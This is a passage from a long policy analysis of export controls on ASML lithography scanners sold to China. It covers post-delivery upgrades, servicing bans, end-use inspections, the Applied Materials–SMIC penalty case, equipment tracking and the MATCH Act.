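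The Dutch ban on the newest immersion machines avoided the problem by stopping new sales to all four fabs at once, whoever owned them. But extending that approach to older equipment would stop many more sales. For four of the five toolmakers, companies already restricted by February 2025 provided 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. The other 55 percent came from companies that were not on any of the three lists at that point.

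## Machines upgraded after delivery

On 19 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese fabs had used parts and engineers from outside ASML to improve the performance of ASML immersion machines they already owned. A fab could therefore buy a scanner lawfully and then upgrade it into one that ASML could not lawfully have sold to that fab.

### What the reports describe

The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. Fudzilla's summary of the report, *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), says the fabs fitted better wafer stages, lenses and sensors to older machines such as the NXT:1980i. A second account, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, adds control systems to the list and says the work had been going on for about a year at several leading fabs, including SMIC's. It remains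 unclear whether SMIC or Huawei obtained all the improvements.

ASML replied that it obeys the law and does not support upgrades beyond the permitted performance. Both accounts attribute the work to other engineers.

Several sources told the newspaper about the upgrades, so the basic claim is credible. But neither account gives the number of machines upgraded or an overlay figure from before or after the work, so the total effect could be small or large.

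The American Enterprise Institute writes that ASML's machines were "shipped legally and then upgraded" to make chips that had previously required EUV. This overstates what the upgrades do, since an unmodified NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips. The institute also cites a 28 nm machine that SMIC now uses for 7 nm, but that machine is the Chinese-made scanner from Yuliangsheng.

The upgrades probably matter most for yield and output at 7 nm, and for attempts to make more advanced chips. The research firm TechInsights found that SMIC had used multipatterning to go beyond 7 nm in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, according to Fudzilla. SMIC could have printed that chip on an upgraded machine or on an NXT:2050i bought before the ban.

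### How better overlay crosses the line

The NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, needs only a small improvement to reach the 1.50 nm limit of the China-wide ban:

(1.6 − 1.5) ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 percent

Matching the 1.4 nm overlay of an NXT:2000i would require cutting overlay error by 12.5 percent, from 1.6 nm. ASML specifies "1.6 nm or better", so some machines may start closer to the limit.

The wafer stage matters because position errors, vibration and heat drift all shift the printed pattern. Better sensors locate the alignment marks more accurately, and a lens with less distortion makes it easier to match one scanner to another. These upgrades let the scanner place each line more accurately. They don't change the wavelength and don't need to change the aperture, so the scanner still can't print a finer line in one exposure.

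Small gains count for more in multipatterning because the errors of the separate exposures accumulate, as the lithography expert Chris Mack notes in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. As a simple illustration, suppose that a fab aligns two exposures to the same earlier layer and that their errors are independent. The error between the two exposures is then √2 times the error of each:

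NXT:1980Di, matched machines: √2 × 2.5 nm = 3.5 nm

NXT:2100i, matched machines: √2 × 1.3 nm = 1.8 nm

On lines 20 nm wide, that is 18 percent of the width in the first case and 9 percent in the second. An upgraded NXT:1980Di would probably fall between them.

Better overlay also saves machine time. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wafers a fab reprints because of overlay errors from 30 percent to 20 percent. Every 100 good layers then take 120 exposures instead of 130, so 24 scanners can do the work of 26. In this hypothetical case, a fab with 24 scanners gains the equivalent of two more without importing any.

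### Why both approaches struggle

A fab-specific restriction can easily miss an upgrade, because the machine stays with its original buyer, which may never have been on a list. An inspector checking serial numbers would find nothing missing, as with SMIC's reported wafer bridge. The upgrade does not bring a fab that makes only 28 nm chips under the American end-use rule, and the rule already applied to a fab that makes 7 nm chips.

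Whether an upgrade counts as diversion depends mostly on whether the parts needed an export licence. An exporter that ships a part without a required licence has broken the law. But if the parts needed no licence, and no contract or licence condition forbade the work, the upgrade may be lawful.

A China-wide ban on new sales does not cover these machines either. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, about 270 of them NXT:1980i models. According to the article, the total is plausible, but nobody can reconstruct the yearly numbers from ASML's accounts, and it is unclear how many of the machines are running. A ban would give their owners more reason to upgrade them.

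A ban's timing still matters, because fabs can upgrade only the machines they have. By the same estimate, fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If the estimate is right, a China-wide ban on that model from the start of 2024 would have kept out about two thirds of the machines that fabs might now upgrade.

### Judging a machine by what it could become

The American Enterprise Institute proposes "capability-based" controls. Regulators would set limits on measurable properties, such as aperture, wavelength and overlay, regardless of what chips the buyer says it will make. The controls would cover any machine that could make advanced chips after refurbishment. Officials would not have to prove that an exporter knew of planned misuse.

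The existing rules classify scanners by resolution and overlay, based on their performance when the manufacturer delivers them. The institute's proposal adds a test of what a machine could do after refurbishment but gives no numerical limits.

Those limits would be hard to set. ASML advertises upgrades to its latest technology for every NXT machine. Regulators who counted every possible upgrade would therefore have to restrict the whole range, including the NXT:1965Ci, which falls just outside the current limits. The institute also wants a countrywide presumption of denial, so the result would be close to a China-wide ban on immersion machines.

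Regulators could instead count only upgrades that engineers outside ASML can carry out. That would allow more sales to ordinary fabs, but regulators would have to update the rule as Chinese engineers improved, and they would usually learn of the improvement late. One benefit of either version is that a scanner slowed or degraded only by its software would count at its full performance.

### Parts and software

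The institute proposes controlling whole machines first and leaving components to later legislation. This order makes sense for stopping new machines, but it does less to prevent upgrades, because a fab that already owns the scanner needs only the parts.

Many parts remain outside the controls. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported in July 2026 that export controls did not cover most of the older DUV machines, parts and services that ASML supplies to China. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* describes a finding by the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur that an ASML component had gone to a research institute of CETC, a state-owned military electronics group. The Dutch government answered that not all components need a licence. The case shows that some parts are not controlled even when the buyer is sensitive,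 though it does not involve an upgraded scanner.

China's dependence also varies by part. The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says that a DUV machine has roughly a dozen major groups of components and that China lags in two of them, lenses and light sources. Controls on those two should therefore have the most effect. But a better light source does little for overlay, and China may find the foreign stages and sensors used in the reported upgrades easier to replace than lenses or light sources.

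Even with a well-chosen list of parts, regulators must still distinguish repairs from upgrades, which Tom's Hardware calls technically and legally difficult, especially when outside engineers do the work. If a fab replaces a worn stage with an identical new one, overlay improves compared with the day before but not compared with the day of delivery. Regulators therefore need to specify which of those days is the baseline for judging an upgrade.

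Software can improve overlay without new hardware. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could "jailbreak" DUV machines for multipatterning, as the American Enterprise Institute put it. ASML confirmed that the new rules added software and measuring technology to the restricted list. The institute considers the software rule useful but insufficient, because China has a strong software industry of its own. A control on ASML's software can't stop a Chinese company from writing its own, although the company would have to do so without ASML's knowledge of the machine.

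### What engineers may do now

The United States has the strictest rules on servicing. It bars its companies and citizens from servicing any equipment at an advanced fab in China without a licence. According to McGuire, American companies responded by stopping all maintenance at those fabs, including remote support.

The Dutch and Japanese governments largely do not restrict servicing, even of controlled machines or at advanced fabs. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities. The main limit on ASML is on upgrades. It may maintain machines in China, but Fudzilla reports that it may not improve their overlay accuracy or throughput by more than 1 percent. An NXT:1980Di's overlay could therefore improve by only 0.016 nm, far too little to reach the 1.50 nm threshold. The limit does not stop engineers who don't work for ASML from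 making larger improvements.

Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that American officials were pressing the Dutch government to stop the servicing of machines sold before its controls began. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply parts for them, which were due to expire at the end of that year. ASML was still servicing machines in China in December 2025, according to CNAS, but that does not show what happened to the licences for its best models.

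BIS was also preparing tougher servicing rules in late 2025, though the trade truce with China put them in doubt. In November 2026 a general end to servicing was still a proposal, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The MATCH Act is one attempt to turn that proposal into law.

### How long the machines would last without ASML

The case for a servicing ban depends on how quickly the machines would deteriorate without maintenance, and there is little evidence for the published estimates. CNAS reported that the machines need maintenance every six months, citing one unnamed expert. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the figure but cites only CNAS, so its report is not independent evidence. CNAS also says, without giving data, that cutting off servicing would "significantly degrade" China's machines in a year.

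IO+ estimates that the decline would take 12 to 18 months, after which yields would suffer, but gives no source for the figure. McGuire believes that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. His government experience gives this view some weight, but he does not explain how he reached it. In 2024, the trade news site Evertiq predicted that the affected machines would stop working from 2025, once support ended. Servicing has continued, so nobody has yet tested these predictions on the Chinese machines as a whole.

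ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees with them. 快科技 reports that he told a forum in November 2026, with an American under secretary of state present, that the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. He knows the machines better than any think tank does, but his company earns money from servicing them, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to IO+.

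In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) also expects Chinese engineers to take over. The pseudonymous author, probably the same person as Graphien, claims 30 years of experience in lithography. According to Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, a German summary of the article, Chinese fabs already have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of spare parts, and local companies could hire ASML's specialists. The summary does not specify how long this would keep the machines running.

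The upgrade reports are evidence against the strongest claims that Chinese fabs depend on ASML. CNAS writes that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, but engineers who can replace a wafer stage and recalibrate the scanner can probably do much of the routine work too. Rare, serious failures may be a bigger problem. Graphien wrote in 2023 that immersion scanners can run for months without intervention, but that ASML sends a large team within hours of a serious breakdown. An unverified report in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) suggests that Chinese engineers still sometimes need ASML's help.

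Both sides may be partly right, because a scanner can keep running while its overlay gets worse. A machine whose overlay error grows from 2.5 to 4 nm may still be good enough for many 28 nm layers but cause heavy yield losses at 7 nm. A servicing ban could therefore reduce AI chip output well before the scanners stopped running.

Owners could also take some machines apart to repair others. Suppose that 300 machines are running without ASML's support, and that each year a tenth of them fail for want of a part that China cannot make. If one broken machine can supply parts for four others, the fleet shrinks by only 2 percent a year:

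300 × 0.98^5 = 271 machines after five years

This works only if the machines fail in different places. If the same part wears out in all of them, a broken machine has no good copy to offer, and the fleet shrinks by 10 percent a year:

300 × 0.90^5 = 177 machines after five years

These rates are invented. New machines would help, and IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Those machines could also supply unworn parts.

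@lithos_graphein's main objection to a servicing ban is that it would help China learn to build scanners. ASML's machines produce data that even the fabs running them can't see, and ASML uses it to develop new models. If a Chinese toolmaker took over the servicing, @lithos_graphein argues, it could study that data and copy the machines part by part. CNAS expects a ban to slow China's efforts to build scanners, because China has few high-end lithography engineers and they would have less time to design new machines if they had to maintain old ones. Repair work does teach engineers how a machine is built, but Chinese companies can already take apart scanners they own, so a ban would mainly give them the data and a stronger reason to learn.

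A ban might also hurt fabs making older chips before it hurt those making AI chips. On the earlier estimate, SMIC needed between 8 and 23 scanners to print 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and even 177 working machines would be several times that number. If their owners could agree to share them, or the Chinese government forced them to, the scanners in the best condition could go to AI chips while fabs making older chips bore most of the losses. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft would instead restrict parts and maintenance only at advanced fabs. This would spare the others, but suppliers would again have to find out which fabs are advanced. The American Enterprise Institute prefers to tie servicing limits to the machine's specifications, so that an unlisted fab could not keep a capable scanner in good condition for a listed fab.

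## Checking compliance inside China

If Dutch officials license an NXT:1980i for a fab in Shanghai that promises to make only 28 nm chips, no single authority can check that promise once the machine arrives. ASML's engineers know the machine but can't force the fab to answer questions. The Dutch government has authority over ASML but not over the fab. The US government employs inspectors for this kind of work, but they need China's permission to visit and may have no jurisdiction over a machine shipped from the Netherlands.

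### One scanner, from licence to production

Before the machine ships, the fab signs a statement naming the site and the intended use. Inspectors can later compare the statement with what they find, though the statement alone can't reveal a lie. Signing it can also make a later switch to 7 nm production a breach, when the fab might otherwise have broken no rule.

ASML has to check the buyer as well. A case against the American toolmaker Applied Materials shows how a supplier's checks can fail. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually released those that met the criteria on a checklist. The checklist applied the wrong legal test, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

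Dutch customs officers can compare the export declaration with the licence when the machine leaves, but they don't see a later move from one Chinese fab to another, because the machine doesn't cross a border. ASML's engineers install the machine, so they know which room it starts in. They would probably notice if another company's staff were running the fab, but by then the machine is already in China.

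Once production begins, most of the evidence comes from ASML's service visits, machine data and occasional visits by officials. Outsiders can also take apart finished chips or study satellite images. These methods are best at detecting large changes. SMIC already has far more DUV machines than its 7 nm output needs, so an analyst counting its chips would not notice two extra machines.

An employee could know about any form of diversion, including one that is still being planned. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to reward people who report export violations. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. At those rates, an informant whose report led to the $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials would have received between $25 million and $76 million. An engineer who works for a foreign supplier and lives outside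 China could claim such a reward at much less personal risk than a fab employee.

| Check | Who can make it | Routes of diversion it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | Licensing officials | None alone, but it helps to prove relocation, a change of use or a front buyer later | Any lie that nobody follows up |
| Checks on the buyer | ASML | Front buyers and some third-country shipments | Changes of plan after delivery |
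| Customs records | Customs services of exporting countries | Third-country shipments and imported parts for upgrades | Moves inside China |
| Installation | ASML's engineers | Front buyers and third-country shipments | Everything that happens later |
| Official visit | A foreign government with China's consent | Relocation and third-country shipments; sometimes front buyers and upgrades | A change of use that the fab pauses for the visit |
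| Servicing visit | ASML's engineers | Relocation and upgrades; sometimes a change of use | Whose chips the machine prints |
| Machine data | ASML, if the fab shares the data | Relocation, upgrades and possibly a change of use | Front buyers |
| Chip teardown | Anyone who can buy the chip | A possible change of use somewhere | Which scanner printed the chip |
| Satellite images | Anyone with access to them | Signs of a front buyer, such as a fab that never opens | Everything indoors |
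| Whistleblower | Staff of the fab, supplier or dealer | All five | Whatever nobody reports |

### American end-use checks

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. Its officers may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, which gives them a chance to catch a front buyer. They may also visit after delivery (a "post-shipment verification") to see whether the equipment is where the buyer said it would be.

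In China, both kinds depend on the Chinese government. According to the February 2026 letter from eight House members, published by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, inspectors need permission in advance, a visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the visitors. The wait gives the fab time to prepare, and employees are unlikely to say anything useful in front of the escorts.

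The wait does most harm to checks for a change of use. Suppose that one batch of wafers in ten at a declared 28 nm fab carries 7 nm patterns. An inspector who arrived unannounced and examined 20 batches at random would probably find at least one:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent

With a month's notice, the fab could finish those batches or move them elsewhere, and the chance of detection would fall to nearly zero. Notice is less useful to a fab that has passed its scanner to someone else, because it would have to retrieve, reinstall and recalibrate the machine before the visit.

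In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to discourage obstruction. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which means more paperwork and no access to licence exceptions. If the obstruction lasts another 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on the Entity List.

More checks went ahead after that, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reported, and BIS had noticed by December 2022 that China was more receptive. The threat probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

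The policy penalises a company only if the visit doesn't take place, so an escorted tour the day before the 60-day deadline is enough to avoid the penalty. The threat of being added to the Entity List also puts little pressure on companies such as SMIC that are already on it.

### How much can BIS inspect?

BIS made more than 1,100 end-use checks in over 50 countries in 2022. According to findings in a bill before the U.S. Congress, it made more than 1,400 in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, and only 11 export control officers were stationed abroad in 2025. At the 2024 workload, each officer would have to make about 127 checks a year, or roughly one every two working days, often across several countries.

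The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers carry out post-shipment verifications on less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. That figure covers everything from electronic parts to factory equipment. Immersion scanners are much easier to inspect because there are so few of them, and inspectors could probably count them all by visiting a few dozen fabs.

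Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle than numbers. American end-use checks cover goods under American export rules, and most of these scanners were exported from the Netherlands, either under Dutch rules or without needing a licence. BIS can ask to inspect an American etching machine in the same fab, but it generally has no legal basis for demanding to inspect the scanner.

BIS has grown, though not mainly to check compliance in China. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60 percent of the increase in funding came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mostly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects American communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

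The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $239 million for defence-related work in fiscal year 2026, about twice what it received for this work in 2024 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). The money would support enforcement in the United States and abroad, including end-use checks. With more officers, the bureau could make more visits and respond faster when China grants permission, but China could still refuse.

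A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). These reports would be useful for checking on immersion scanners only if they separated visits to fabs from visits to other businesses, and completed inspections from brief escorted tours.

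### What Dutch and Japanese officials do after export

Much less is public about Dutch and Japanese checks after delivery. The Dutch foreign ministry says it enforces its licensing rules very strictly and "steps in where necessary", but this statement does not indicate how often officials check machines in Chinese fabs.

The Dutch government has one advantage over BIS because ASML is in the Netherlands. Dutch officials could ask the company for serial numbers, delivery addresses and service records without China's cooperation. They could also make a licence conditional on regular reports about the machine. Japanese officials could do the same with Nikon. A supplier's records would be more useful for finding a missing machine or an unauthorised upgrade than for finding out what an approved machine prints.

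Suppliers may be reluctant to collect evidence for the US government. The Economist reports that China recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls. ASML might face less risk if it reported to the Dutch government under Dutch law, but a Chinese fab could still refuse to share data or choose another supplier for its next machine.

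### Applied Materials and SMIC

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. It built them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some customers, it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. It would partly build each implanter in Gloucester and send it, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test the implanter and ship it to SMIC.

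On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with this equipment. The next day a manager responded that "we need to go into hyper drive" on the plan to ship through South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Between March 2021 and June 2022 Applied sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters through South Korea without a licence. Six SMIC subsidiaries, including SMIC South, received implanters.

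BIS also charged the company with attempting two shipments, worth $3.9 million each, in November 2020 and July 2022. The research firm Kharon notes that BIS does not explain why the shipments failed.

The total value was:

$118,450,150 + 2 × $3,900,000 = $126,250,150

Applied believed that the work in South Korea turned the implanters into foreign products outside American rules. This idea, "substantial transformation", comes from customs law and is not in American export rules. Bureau of Industry and Security officials concluded that the implanters were still American because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there. They described the company's view as a misunderstanding, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), reads the order as citing evidence of active evasion.

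The case became public slowly. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent Applied a subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. Applied disclosed it in a company filing that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). Freifeld's *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* (Reuters, 2023) then revealed that prosecutors were investigating shipments through South Korea. BIS and the securities regulator sent their own subpoenas in November 2023 and February 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas from US government agencies*.

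BIS announced the settlement in February 2026, nearly five years after the first shipment and three and a half years after the first subpoena. It did not say in the order what first alerted investigators. BIS relied on Applied's internal emails and production records, which investigators could obtain without entering China. An inspection at SMIC would not have revealed any diversion, because Applied had sent the implanters there itself.

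Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows. It must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for two years. If it fails to pay or complete the audits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ban it from exporting for three years. The staff and executives responsible no longer work at the company, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their inquiries without action.

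The penalty did not take the implanters back from SMIC. SMIC had told Applied that these machines were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing fabs, and it may have been using some of them for almost five years by the time of the settlement. Enforcement this late may deter other sellers, but it does little about machines already in use.

Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company makes a 40 percent profit on illegal sales and faces a fine of twice their value. It would expect to lose money only if the chance of a fine were above:

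0.40 ÷ 2 = 20 percent

The profit margin is hypothetical, and a company also risks prosecution, damage to its reputation and the loss of future exports. But a supplier may fear losing more than one order. Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. A manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Matching rules in other countries would have reduced that pressure.

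The case supports controls on named buyers when the government enforcing them can act against the seller. BIS only had to show that American equipment had gone to SMIC without a licence, and didn't need to know what SMIC made with it. A China-wide ban would not have settled the matter any sooner, because the disagreement was about whether the implanters were American, not who bought them. BIS has since extended its rules to some foreign-made equipment for SMIC, as the law firm Fenwick notes, so sellers now have less to gain from moving production abroad.

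### The allegation about an EUV machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine there, or any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Reuters).

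ASML backed its denial with an internal presentation, obtained by Bloomberg, that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, the presentation said that working machines continuously send data to ASML, so the company would notice if one were disconnected. It also said that customers cannot take apart, move and reinstall one of the 180-ton machines without ASML's help. The only EUV machine SMIC ever bought is still in the Netherlands.

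Counting the machines outside China can test a China-wide ban without requiring access to China. If ASML built 340 machines and an auditor finds 340 elsewhere, none can be in China. The auditor would mostly visit companies in friendly countries. Retired machines would need the closest attention, since a machine that is switched off sends no data. ASML has an interest in the result, so an independent count would be stronger evidence than the company's own account.

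Counting whole machines would not show whether parts had reached China. Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV, including systems for transporting the machines. They declined to show it, citing its sensitivity. ASML's denial does not necessarily contradict this claim, because transport equipment is not used in an EUV machine. The Economist found that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other companies.

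China's own EUV project makes evidence from chip teardowns harder to interpret. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, which had not yet made working chips. If a chip printed with EUV light appeared in China, a teardown would not show whether a smuggled ASML machine or a Chinese one had made it.

People briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". In early July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his government was not investigating it but would if there were something to investigate. On the public evidence, ASML's account is more convincing for complete machines. The claim about parts remains open because the US government has not published evidence that others can examine.

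The same count would be less conclusive for the newest immersion machines, because an auditor would first have to subtract the ones Chinese fabs bought before the ban. Many Chinese fabs lawfully own the NXT:1980i, so an auditor would learn little from counting those machines elsewhere.

### What an inspector has to establish

An inspector examining a scanner needs different evidence to check compliance with a China-wide ban than with fab-specific restrictions. The table assumes that the ban covers the scanner's model.

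| Question | China-wide ban | Fab-specific restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | Needed | Needed |
| When did it arrive, and did an exception cover it? | Needed if China has lawful machines of that model | Needed |
| Who really owns or runs the fab? | Needed only for exceptions, such as those for foreign owners | Needed |
| Is the machine at its approved site? | Needed only for machines that arrived lawfully | Needed |
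| What has it been printing? | Not needed to show that a new machine breached the ban | Needed if the rule or licence limits its use |
| Has anyone improved it? | Needed for an older model near the legal limit | Needed, for the same reason |

An inspector can usually find the model and serial number on the machine and compare them with ASML's records. Finding out what the machine has printed is harder because it requires production logs, masks or wafers, all of which the fab controls and could replace before the visit. Establishing ownership is also harder, since it requires company records and perhaps knowledge of informal, undocumented arrangements. Even if governments extended the ban to the NXT:1980i, inspectors would still face these questions about use and ownership for every machine already in China.

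### Location tracking

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends location tracking for any chipmaking equipment that suppliers may still sell to China. It also recommends that suppliers sell only to the final user and notify BIS of exports. These two measures would support the tracking, since a tracker is useful only if officials know where the machine is supposed to be.

Satellite navigation works poorly inside a fab, so a tracker would need another method. It could exchange messages with servers at known locations and measure the delay. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond error in the round-trip time changes the estimated distance by about 100 km. This precision is enough to distinguish Shanghai from Shenzhen, which are about 1,200 km apart, but not two fabs in the same city. Someone could add delay to make the machine appear farther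 from a server, but could not make the signal travel faster.

A motion sensor or a seal on the frame would be better at detecting a short move. A scanner has to be taken apart before it leaves the building, so it would be hard to move without disturbing either. The scanner could also be designed to stop working after a move until ASML had checked it, but that would require software the fab could not replace.

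Owners might tamper with any of these devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that controls built into AI chips should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because nobody can make a chip completely tamper-proof. The same standard seems sensible for scanners. But a broken seal or a silent tracker would only give officials a reason to visit, and they would still need China's permission. A supplier would not need permission to withhold parts and service until it had an explanation.

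Tracking is much better at revealing relocation than the other routes of diversion. A front buyer's machine would be at its declared address, and a fab could switch to 7 nm without moving anything. A tracker would not detect SMIC's reported wafer bridge, because only the wafers would move. It would also miss an upgrade unless it checked that the original stage and sensors were still in place.

Detecting a change of use would require data from the machine about what it does. A log of masks, alignment settings and exposures might show whether a fab was using multipatterning, but it could also reveal trade secrets about customers' designs and the fab's yield, so fabs would resist sending it abroad. Ansari warns that existing performance counters on AI chips are a weak basis for enforcement because engineers designed them for debugging and users can access them through the chip's firmware. Scanner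 logs designed for maintenance may have a similar weakness, especially if outside engineers have already changed the machine's software.

A tracker would still be worth fitting to new machines if governments continue to allow their sale. It would cost little compared with the scanner and could reveal that a machine had been moved to another city without officials having to visit. Fitting trackers to machines already in China would be harder, because their owners did not agree to this when they bought them. ASML might make future service conditional on installing a tracker, but this would work only while the owners still wanted ASML's service.

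### What servicing lets the supplier see

Service engineers probably see more Chinese scanners than any government does. If all 343 immersion machines that Chinese chipmakers are thought to have imported were still running, and ASML visited each of them every six months, as the CNAS estimate suggests, it would make:

343 × 2 = 686 visits a year

That is nearly half the number of end-use checks BIS made worldwide in fiscal year 2024. The six-month interval is uncertain, and some owners may service machines without ASML, so the actual number could be much lower. Even so, engineers who return regularly would have a good chance of noticing a missing scanner or an unfamiliar wafer stage.

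Unlike inspectors, suppliers' engineers go where the customer sends them and work for companies that earn money from continued access. They may notice that a machine's settings have changed without knowing whether a licence forbids the change. Governments could make the engineers' visits more useful by telling suppliers exactly what to report and protecting engineers who report it.

A complete servicing ban would end these visits and probably stop any machine data from reaching ASML. American companies no longer service advanced Chinese fabs, so they have already lost this source of information about their equipment there. A government that expects the scanners to fail quickly without service may accept losing this information. But if Chinese engineers can keep the scanners running, the government would know less about machines that are still making chips.

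Allowing engineers to inspect machines but not repair them would preserve some of this information. But a fab would have little reason to let them in unless they brought something it needed. Governments could offer basic maintenance, but not upgrades, in return for access to the machine and its records. This maintenance would help keep the machines working, including any the fab was secretly using for advanced chips.

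## The MATCH Act and the dispute over extending the ban

Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would extend the China-wide ban from the newest immersion machines to all of them. It would also require American licences for servicing, which could reduce visits by ASML's engineers, now outsiders' best source of information about the machines in China. The Dutch government, ASML and the Chinese government all object to the bill. As of early December 2026, it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill.

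### The version of 2 April

Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill has separate rules for equipment and for fabs.

The equipment rules amount to a China-wide ban. Exporters would need a licence to send listed equipment anywhere in China, and officials would refuse licences as a matter of policy. The list includes all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so officials could not leave out the NXT:1980i. It also includes certain etching and deposition tools and anything that already needs a licence for the whole of China. Before adding other equipment, officials must determine that neither China nor any other "country of concern", such as Russia or Iran, makes a comparable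 product in high volume.

These controls apply to transfers and servicing as well as exports. American export law treats a change of user or use within a country as a transfer, so a Chinese fab would need a licence to pass a scanner to another fab or to switch it to a prohibited use. BIS generally has no such authority today over machines shipped from the Netherlands. It is less clear whether the bill would cover machines delivered years earlier.

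Fabs that foreign companies already own in China are exempt for as long as a company based outside the countries of concern owns and runs them. A fab that Samsung sold to a Chinese buyer would lose its exemption, and a new fab that Samsung built in China would not qualify.

The rules for fabs are stricter but cover fewer buyers. They bar supplying almost any equipment, part or service to "covered facilities", including foreign goods that contain a single chip made with American technology. These facilities include every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips and every fab of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, whatever it makes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers say this would stop the five companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones.

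Under the two sets of rules, what a 28 nm fab in China could buy would depend on who owns it. An independent Chinese fab could not buy an NXT:1980i but could buy an etcher that was not on the list, while an SMIC fab could buy neither. The bill would not stop a fab that TSMC already owns in China from buying either.

The first version also covers any facility that has the same owner as a Chinese toolmaker, or that makes chips at Huawei's direction. PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure have the same owner as the toolmaker SiCarrier, so all three would be covered, as would any new fab their owner founded. BIS's affiliates rule misses sister companies like these. But the definition also includes companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named firms, and it doesn't require their facilities to be in China. Read literally, it would cover the European factories of a chipmaker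 that has a joint venture with Hua Hong. This was probably unintended, and the wording is not in the next version.

### What changed in April and June

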